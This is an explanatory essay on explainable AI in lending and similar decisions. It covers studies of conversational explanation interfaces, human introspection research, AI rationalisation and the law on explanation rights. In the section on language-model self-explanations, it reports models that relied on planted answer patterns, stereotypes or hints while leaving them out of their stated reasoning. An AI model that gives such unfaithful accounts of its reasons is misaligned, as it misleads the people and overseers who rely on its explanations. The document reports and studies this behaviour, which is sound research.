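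The chat group asked only half as many questions as the template group, partly because a single question, such as whether the plan had room for anything else, could trigger many calculations. Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations build on one another. More capable planners may also have used the chat more.

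This experiment also offers evidence on whether people would ask a machine what they ask each other. In a pilot, lay users struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added buttons with suggested questions. In the main study, about 62 per cent of the chat group's questions came from these buttons, and half of all conversations ended after one question and one answer.

### A test without the chat window

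*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that dialogue can improve tested understanding. In the study, 200 lay participants tried to predict how a model would classify people's incomes, at first from intuition alone. In the learning phase, they predicted a case, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted a slightly altered version of the case. Finally, they predicted the initial cases again without explanations.

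Both groups had the same explanations available, including the three most important attributes and the effects of changing an attribute. One group got them all at once in a written report. The other clicked on questions that interested them and got the answers one by one in a chat window. The chat group predicted the model's behavior better, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

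Mindlin and colleagues deliberately did not let participants in this experiment type questions, partly so that the system could not misread them. The benefit must therefore have come from something simpler than natural conversation, probably from choosing what to read and getting it in small portions. A bank could offer applicants the same benefit with a list of questions to click on.

### When the advice is wrong

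*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of both understanding and reliance. In the study, 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

The first group got only the AI's advice. The second also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, and the third had a chatbot that offered the same methods through buttons and menus. The fourth had a version of this chatbot that commented on the features participants had relied on in their first decision. The fifth could type questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose among the same methods. The table gives average percentages. The last two columns include only cases in which the participant's first decision differed from the AI's.

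| Interface | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62 | 74 | 35 | 57 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 50 | 29 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67 | 89 | 60 | 23 |
| Chatbot that commented on the user's reasons | 64 | 85 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63 | 89 | 48 | 11 |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, but none made their decisions significantly more accurate. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if they saw only its advice, and 11 per cent of the time if they used the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot figure was also significantly lower than the dashboard's. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 70 per cent of decisions right, more than any group managed. But the explanations didn't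 help people tell good advice from bad. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction still gives reasons for it, and users need to know enough about lending to see that those reasons are poor.

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that conversation can improve understanding of the AI. But when they tested this hypothesis, they found no significant difference in felt understanding between the dashboard and the chatbots with buttons. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that conversational explanations work better.

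For a more objective measure, He and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared these with the features that most influenced the model. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the model's significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The test is imperfect, because someone who knew which features the model used but disagreed with it would also score badly. But disagreement is unlikely to explain this result, since the group accepted the AI's decision in almost nine cases out of ten. Participants seem to have often accepted the decision without learning which features had influenced it.

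He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers worsened an illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people who felt they understood more and trusted the system more also relied on it more when they shouldn't have. But the experiment didn't measure the illusion, and they added the GPT-4 group after registering their hypotheses. Participants in that group also spent 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so some may have been tired.

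A better test of reliance would give people a chance to outperform the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) proposes a test in which participants predict bicycle rentals with help from a model trained on too little data. They can outperform it if they notice where it goes wrong. The experiment compares a chat assistant to a fixed set of questions and answers, and separately measures accuracy, understanding of the model and the ability to spot its errors. The researchers have tried it on 42 people in preparation for a larger study.

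### Reading too much into an explanation

A system that answers more of users' questions may not correct their misunderstanding of an explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given a fictional applicant, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher card limit, and participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time.

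The first was a chart of how much each feature had contributed, calculated with SHAP. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which showed the smallest changes that would have led to a better outcome. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation curves, each of which showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, participants answered four questions: which three features had affected the score most, whether a particular feature had helped or hurt Alex, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation contains the answers to all four. The contribution chart covers the first two, the curves cover the last two, and the counterfactual covers only the last.

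Participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer they needed, they usually didn't notice and inferred one from their own assumptions, as the applicants in earlier examples did with the bank's letters. For example, all nine used the curves to judge which features mattered most. One said that on-time payment "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important.

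The bank's points formula shows why a curve's steepness is a poor guide to how much a factor affected the score. For the refused applicant, the curve for years in the job rises by 2 points a year, while the curve for debts falls by half a point for each per cent of income. The job curve is steeper, but her debts took 20 points off her score and her years in the job added only 6.

Another participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values were low and that Alex should increase them. In Berman's linear models, someone who reads that a "relatively low" value counted against a person can safely infer that a higher one would have been better. Here the chart didn't show whether the values were low, and even if they were, higher ones wouldn't necessarily have been better in a neural network.

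Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky, after a programming term for simplifications that fail when the details they hide start to matter. An explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another. For example, the curves are adequate for someone who wants to know what would happen if Alex paid more bills on time.

### Why correct answers were not enough

The researchers next showed participants all three explanations side by side, which gave them everything they needed to correct themselves. Most stuck to the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, found that the contribution chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the contribution chart, so they ignored it and used the curves to judge contributions as well.

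Participants then talked to a chatbot. As in SimXAI, a language model chose a suitable explanation method for each question, and the program ran it on the neural network. The chatbot gave people the information they asked for, but they often continued to make the same mistakes. One participant read about feature contributions and still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. Another received the same information and still wanted to rank features by the curves.

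The chatbot answered participants' questions without telling them that they had misread the earlier explanation. Someone who asks which feature matters most and gets a correct list has little reason to reconsider what a steep curve means. This finding comes from only nine people, but it exposes a gap in the four-step design. The system checks which method can answer the question, but not what the question reveals about the user's beliefs.

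### Pointing out the limits

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this check. For each question, it identifies what the user wants to know and compares this with a description, written by the researchers, of the explanation on the screen. The description covers the explanation's purpose, how the method produces it and what users can't infer from it. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows one that can. For example, if a user looks at a curve and asks which feature matters most, the chatbot says that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score, and then shows the contribution chart.

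The design draws on research into how people give up misconceptions. Readers revise a false belief more readily if they read both what is wrong with it and a correct alternative.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people. About half studied the contribution chart and the rest the curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a restricted chatbot, which pointed out what the explanation couldn't show but didn't offer a different explanation. A third used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

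Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using a chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of these. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of these six that people got right.

| Support | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Limits pointed out | 49.7 | 34.3 |
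| Limits pointed out and a suitable explanation shown | 65.7 | 60.6 |

All the differences within each column are statistically significant. The full Navigator raised accuracy on the four questions that had answers by about 13 percentage points for both explanations. This suggests that chatbot users hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell", which would have lowered their accuracy on those questions. They could have picked up that habit because more than three quarters of their own questions had gone beyond what the explanation could show.

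The questions covered the same kinds of mistake that the researchers had found in interviews and written into the Navigator's descriptions. The Navigator may be less effective against misreadings that nobody has foreseen. People who used a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one. The online study had no group with an ordinary question-answering chatbot, so it can't show how much people would have learned from the second explanation alone.

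The study measured whether people understood an explanation, which differs from understanding the model. Someone can know that a curve doesn't rank features and still be unable to predict Alex's score. But anyone who relies on conclusions that an explanation doesn't support will predict the model's output correctly only by luck, so people's understanding of explanations is worth testing separately.

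The Navigator's users learned much more about the explanations than people who had seen only the explanation, but they did not find them significantly easier to understand. Among people with the contribution chart, those who had heard only about its limits rated it as less detailed than those who had heard nothing did. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the warnings that made customers better informed.

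### How much the conversation matters

*Explanations as Dialogues* argues that timing, tone and the history of a conversation help determine whether an explanation works. It supports this with three illustrative stories and no new data. In one, a student, Kimi, gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. The tutor doesn't detect that she is misreading which term to isolate first. A human teacher would have changed approach or asked what she was thinking.

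The results from Explanation Navigator support this part of the argument, because people learned more when the system addressed both a question and the mistaken belief behind it. Mindlin and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the order and amount of information matter, since their two groups had access to the same content.

The claim about tone has less support, since none of these experiments varied tone separately. Natural wording may have made the planning assistant feel more helpful, but it hardly improved people's plans. In He and colleagues' study, users of the chatbot that talked most like a person were the worst at resisting wrong advice.

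Tone could still matter for other outcomes. In another of the paper's stories, Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app about a warning and gets a list of technical readings. She is confused and doesn't mention the warning at her next doctor's appointment. A gentler answer, spread over several turns, might have led her to mention it, which could matter more to her health than knowing how the app works. A study of such an app would need to measure both whether people understood the warning and whether they acted on it.

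*Explanations as Dialogues* uses its third story to acknowledge the danger of a persuasive manner. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it answers that he had mentioned travelling with a child and enjoying the outdoors. This sounds like attentive listening, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with the reason afterwards. The paper calls for trust that matches a system's reliability but doesn't show how to design for it.

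At present, the safest form of dialogue for a bank would be a list of questions that applicants can click on. Each answer would come from the bank's model and include a sentence about what the applicant shouldn't conclude from it. The bank could add free conversation later if tests showed that it helped applicants predict the bank's decisions better and helped staff catch more of the model's mistakes.

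## Whether a system can report its reasons and answer for them

A bank could also let a language model decide on loans and explain its own decisions. When a loan officer explains a refusal, people usually accept that she is describing how she decided. There is an argument that a language model's self-explanations don't deserve the same trust:

1. A person's account of her own decision is evidence of how she made it because she has some access to her reasons, means to report them and has to answer for what she says.
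2. A language model has no access to its reasons, doesn't mean to report anything and answers to nobody.
3. Its self-explanations therefore lack the basis that a person's explanations have.

According to the argument, a self-explanation may be true, but we lack the usual grounds for believing it. Experiments on people have weakened the first premise, and experiments on language models have complicated the second.

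### What people know about their own reasons

In a study presented as a consumer survey, researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons. Virtually everyone denied that position might have influenced them when the researchers asked about it directly.

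Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and other studies to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, someone explaining a choice may be using general beliefs about what causes what to name a plausible cause, rather than remembering how she made the choice.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled how often, on average, students gave the answers the researchers were aiming for, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

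People may also credit the wrong influence. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that Maier had found didn't help people solve the problem. All of these participants credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

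If people explain their own behavior by looking for plausible causes, onlookers should be able to explain it about as well and should make the same mistakes. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, although their participants insisted that the others had made no difference. When the researchers described the experiments to a new group, that group also predicted no effect.

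Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about why they acted as they did. If the real cause is noticeable and plausible, a person will name it, as an onlooker would. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of enormous debts will probably say so. She is more likely to give the wrong reason if the applicant's accent influenced her.

The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, so the results may understate how accurately people usually report their reasons. They also note that their own predictions of what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. Critics objected that the researchers never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that people did have some access to their mental processes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued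 in 1984 that verbal reports are valuable data when combined with other evidence.

A person can also be right about her reason but wrong about what led her to it. Knobe and Malle discuss Jessie, who punishes her son because he broke a window. Someone else might say she punished him because she is a tyrant. This could be true, but she would never have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." Her character belongs to what they call the causal history of her reason.

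Suppose one of the shoppers says she chose the right-hand pair because it felt better made. Her report is true if she did judge it better made and chose it for that reason. She doesn't know that its position led her to judge it that way. The stocking experiment is therefore better evidence that people don't know the causal history of their reasons than that they don't know the reasons themselves. A loan applicant may need to know both. If a loan officer refuses him because he seems unreliable, and he seems unreliable to her because of his accent, she can honestly give unreliability as her reason, but he would want to contest the influence of his accent.

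### Explaining as a person would

If people often invent plausible reasons, a designer might conclude that machines needn't do better. *Rationalization*, a 2018 paper by Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, introduced an approach of this kind, called AI rationalisation, which explains what a system did as if a person had done it. They observe that people don't always have full access to their reasons and make up plausible explanations when pressed, yet others still accept these explanations as giving some insight.

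The researchers tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog dodges cars and crosses a river on logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which produced 225 moves, each with a remark. From these the researchers wrote rules for generating similar remarks, and used the results to train a neural network to translate a situation and a move into a sentence. On three maps, the network's sentence fitted the right rule in 69 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always using the most common rule. The paper also reports that people found the rationalisations more satisfying than the alternatives, which included a robot that only announced its moves and one that only gave numbers.

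The network's input was the layout of the game and the frog's position before and after the move. It contained nothing about how the program had chosen the move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. Accuracy here means agreement with what a human player would have said. A bank could build a similar system by recording loan officers as they think aloud, but applicants would then receive a loan officer's reasons for a decision made by a program.

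The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually did it. A rationalisation can state a good normative reason for a move, such as a car coming from the left. Someone working alongside the program may need nothing more to judge whether the move makes sense. Ehsan and colleagues accept that a rationalisation need not reflect the real decision process, and recommend supplementing it when people need a more accurate explanation. A refused applicant needs one because she may act for years on what the bank tells her.

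The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems. If a person's stated reason turns out to have played no part in her decision, we treat this as a mistake, and she will usually withdraw the reason. But a system built to rationalise would be working as its designers intended when it gave such a reason.

### Testing what a model leaves out

A language model can rationalise even though nobody designs it specifically to do so. It learns from an enormous amount of human text, including people's explanations of themselves, so it can produce a typical explanation whether or not that explanation fits its own case.

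Berman argues that an explanation given after the answer is unreliable because a language model produces one word at a time without maintaining an internal state, so it can't look up how it reached the answer. This claim is too strong, because a model producing later words can draw on much of what it computed while processing earlier ones. Information about how it reached the answer may therefore be available, but only experiments can show whether the model uses it.

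Researchers test whether a system reports its reasons accurately in much the same way as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They add something that they know can influence the answer, check that the answer changes, and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. They justified their choices with arguments about the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers also found that stereotypes about groups such as ethnic minorities influenced answers without appearing in the explanations.

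These models had written out their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. Unlike reasons requested afterwards, the written steps could help produce the answer, which might make them safer to rely on. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models used these steps by altering them, for example by cutting them short or inserting a mistake. The final answer didn't always change. When it stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the altered part.

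Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In one such study, published by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may be out of date.

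If a model's reasoning mentions the applicant's nationality, the bank has good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, the bank has learned very little, because a model can use information without mentioning it. A better test is to change the nationality on the application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

### Training a model to describe its own computations

A model that doesn't describe itself accurately when simply asked might learn to do so. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. The model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers, called features, that respond to particular kinds of text. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description of it is "city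 names".

For each feature, the researchers took a description from existing interpretability methods, which analyse a model from outside. They inserted the feature into a copy of the model in place of an ordinary word and trained the copy to produce the description. They also trained other models to describe the same features, then tested all the models on features they had not been trained on.

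The table's first measure is how closely the descriptions matched the existing ones, scored from 0 to 100 by another language model. The second is how well descriptions of complete internal states predicted which words would activate those states, given as a correlation multiplied by 100. Complete states are a harder test because training covered only single features.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | New features | Complete states |
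|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40 | 43 |

Training clearly helped with features. The trained copy also did better than Qwen and, on complete states, better than its much larger relative. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. But the model's predecessor described the model's features just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similarity between the explaining model and the one it explains, not from self-description.

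The researchers also trained copies to predict how an answer would change if somebody altered an internal state or removed part of the input, such as a hint. They report an advantage for self-explanation in these tasks too. Predicting the effect of removing part of the input is closest to what an applicant may want to know, such as whether the bank would have lent to her if her application hadn't mentioned her age.

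These self-explanations are only as good as the interpretability methods that supplied the training answers, since a copy will learn their mistakes too. Training also changes the copy, so it describes the original model and not itself.

### Whether this is introspection

Researchers disagree about what such results show. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a model has an advantage in describing its own internal states simply because it already works with the same representations, whereas another model first has to learn to read them. On this view, the advantage comes from how the models are built and doesn't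 show that they introspect in the way people are thought to.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition. A system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. A model that has just produced a very odd sentence can infer that its temperature is high, but so can anyone who reads the sentence. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. This result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain themselves as an onlooker would.

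An applicant needs a correct explanation, whichever model supplies it, so she doesn't need to settle this dispute. If a closely related model can describe a system as well as the system describes itself, a regulator could use that model to check the bank's explanations independently.

It matters more whether a description depends on the internal state it is supposed to describe. A loan officer who has noticed that debt is usually the reason for a refusal could say "debt" every time and be right quite often without opening a file. Models can learn to do the same. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports produced a causal bypass, meaning that the reports didn't depend on the internal signal. Intervening during training fixed this. But the study used simple signals, chosen so that researchers could check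 the mechanism, and a model's reasons for refusing a loan would be far more complicated.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that models can pass standard tests of whether they can put internal states into words without any access to those states, so a high score is not enough to show that they have this ability. A better test is to change the state and see whether the description changes with it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in 2025 by inserting the internal pattern for text in capital letters into a model. The model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept", but even the best models correctly reported such insertions only about a fifth of the time.

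The second premise is therefore too sweeping, because models can have some access to their internal states, and training can improve it. But a bank that simply asks an ordinary language model for its reasons has no grounds for assuming that the answer uses that access.

### Predicting what a system will do

Researchers can also judge an explanation without looking inside the model, by measuring simulatability, or how well people can predict what the model will do. For a language model, they show people a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and ask them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question.

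The result depends on which new questions they choose. The small study with 28 participants described in the previous section, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared several ways of choosing them. It started from yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote three sets of new questions. The researchers produced four more by changing features related to Grice's maxims:

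- They changed an assumption behind the question. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" became a question about whether a president would visit if France had one instead of a king.
- They replaced a word with a related one, so that a cheetah had to outrun a sports car and not just a car.
- They weakened or strengthened a quantity, for example by asking whether some birds fly instead of whether all do.
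- They added information, such as the fact that the animal somebody wants as a pet is a large wild tiger.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered the original questions and explained their answers. Two judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, then tried to predict the answers to the new questions. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. It made almost no difference whether a model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

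These gains are less impressive than they look. A judge could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 had reasoned step by step and the new question contained added information, the weaker judge guessed 67.4 per cent of the time without the explanation and was right in 89.4 per cent of its guesses. With the explanation, it guessed 94.8 per cent of the time and was right in 86.3 per cent of its guesses. Its overall accuracy therefore rose from

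0.674 × 0.894 = 0.603 to 0.948 × 0.863 = 0.818,

although its guesses had become slightly less reliable. The explanation mainly made the judge more willing to guess.

The human participants had to guess every time, which may be why explanations hardly improved their accuracy. They improved most on questions with added information (from 76 to 82 per cent). On questions that changed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss both without the explanation (36 per cent) and with it (40 per cent). Explanations made almost no difference on questions written by language models.

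Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped some of them when it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. But a vivid detail could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Predictions based on such details were sometimes wrong when the participant's earlier guess had been right.

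The paper is also inconsistent about what participants saw. Its main text describes the explanations as reasons for the original answer, but the instructions to participants describe them as reasoning about the new question. Either way, the study gives little support to the idea that self-explanations help people predict a model's behavior.

### When a false explanation predicts well

An unfaithful explanation can still be a good guide to what a system will do. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 40 live in the district, and 37 of them have low incomes, compared with only 2 of the other 60. A language model explains that the refusals happen because the bank turns down people with low incomes.

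Anyone who believes this will predict 95 of the 100 decisions correctly. They will be wrong only about the 3 people with good incomes in the district and the 2 people with low incomes elsewhere. The explanation is good enough for a broker who wants to know roughly how many clients the bank will refuse.

A rule that merely fits most applicants misleads an applicant in the district, who may work for years to raise her income and be refused again. It also hides from a regulator that the bank discriminates by address. The rule doesn't show either of them what would happen if only one fact changed, which is what they need to know.

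A simulatability test would expose the false explanation if it included enough of the five unusual applicants. Somebody therefore has to suspect that the address matters and choose test cases in which the usual link between address and income doesn't hold. If an explanation scores well on ordinary cases, a bank should claim only that it helps people predict the system's decisions in ordinary cases.

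### Meaning to report and having to answer

The other parts of the argument concern what a speaker does with her knowledge. On the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, a loan officer who tells an applicant that her debts were the reason for a refusal authorises the applicant to rely on that statement and commits herself to defending it if challenged. If the applicant pays off her debts and is refused again, she can demand an answer. The officer knows that she would then have to give a further reason, admit a mistake or lose the applicant's trust, and this gives her a motive to be careful.

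Accountability doesn't guarantee honesty. The caseworker who refused Oliver because of his neighbourhood gave a different reason in the letter. But if Oliver found out, he could accuse the caseworker. A language model can apologise when a user points out a mistake, but it loses nothing by being wrong and may repeat the mistake in the next conversation.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a system asserts anything. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when those outputs are wrong. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first condition. One that developers have also trained to be correct may meet the first condition but still fails the second.

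However, people ask chatbots for information, rely on the answers and correct them, much as they do with a human speaker. Developers also penalise false answers during training. It is doubtful whether this counts as a sanction, because users don't impose it and it isn't clear that the model has anything to lose. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a middle position. They compare chatbots to young children who are learning to make assertions, and call what both produce proto-assertions.

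Training a model to describe its own computations is relevant to the first of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. If developers reward a description only when it matches what happened inside the model, the description has the function of reporting, whether or not the model intends anything. That function might be enough to replace the requirement that the speaker means to report her reasons, but it does nothing to make the model answerable.

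A bank can answer for the explanation instead. On this view, an organisation that puts a chatbot in front of the public speaks through it, as it does through a printed letter. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate him.

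A listener can hold a bank responsible for its language model's explanations, but that does not mean anybody at the bank knows the reasons for a decision. A press officer can normally ask the people who made a decision before she speaks for them, but if a language model both decides and explains, there may be nobody at the bank who knows whether the explanation is true. The bank will still have to answer for it, so it has good reason to permit only explanations it can check.

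The argument's conclusion is therefore mostly right about language models as banks could use them today. But the models' self-explanations could still be evidence if researchers showed that they reliably match how the output changes when the inputs change. A thermometer has no intentions and can't be held accountable, but we trust its readings because somebody has compared it with other thermometers. This is a different basis from the one we have for trusting people, and so far few self-explanations have it.

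### "I don't know, but the results says"

A respondent in Berman's personality experiment asked the operator, "Why do you think I'm a very aggreeable person?", then corrected the last words to "disagreeable". The operator began with "I don't know, but the results says", listed the musical tastes that go with a high score, and added that the respondent might have other preferences.

The respondent assumed that the operator had made the judgement. If the operator had only listed the musical preferences, the respondent might have kept believing this and taken the score for one person's opinion of another. The operator corrected the assumption with "I don't know" and identified the source with "the results says". The reply was less helpful about the respondent's own score because it described only what leads to a high one.

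Berman suggests that a system might need to make a similar correction. If a patient asks a health chatbot why "it" predicts a certain outcome from surgery, the chatbot should make clear that the prediction comes from a statistical model, even if she didn't ask about the source. Otherwise she may think she can change the prediction by arguing with the chatbot, or that the chatbot has considered everything she has told it.

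A model might score a loan application, an attribution method might estimate which facts affected the score, and a language model might turn that estimate into an explanation. The applicant doesn't need to know about each step, but she does need to know if the stated reason is only an estimate. A bank could write, "Our scoring model refused your application. We estimate that your debts were the main reason, but we can't be certain."

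An organisation must not avoid responsibility for a judgement by naming the system that produced it. The operator could reasonably say "I don't know" because nobody expected a volunteer in an experiment to answer for the results. A bank employee who gave only that answer would leave the applicant with nobody to challenge. The Swedish employment service made the opposite mistake when it called the tool's result "our assessment" and put a caseworker's signature under it. Readers could tell from this wording whom to hold responsible, but not where the judgement came from. A good explanation identifies both the system that produced the judgement and the organisation that will answer for it.

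### What EU law requires

European law places the duty to explain on organisations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment.

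The court held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, which rules out both the bare algorithm and the 8,500-word account of a random forest. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

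The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness. Neither a plausible account of why lenders generally refuse people nor a language model's rationalisation would meet this standard. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is practical because a company can test such changes even on an opaque model. But like other counterfactual explanations, it could leave the applicant born abroad unaware that the bank had deducted points for his birthplace.

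Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the right to decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

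Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from August 2026. But the article depends on the Act's rules about which systems count as high-risk, and the EU has since postponed the duties for those systems until at least December 2027. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, not a full account of the model's reasoning. A caseworker who overrules a tool can explain her own grounds and say what the tool recommended. But if she follows the tool, its reasons are the main elements, and she can explain them only if her employer chose a tool whose reasons the employer can find out.
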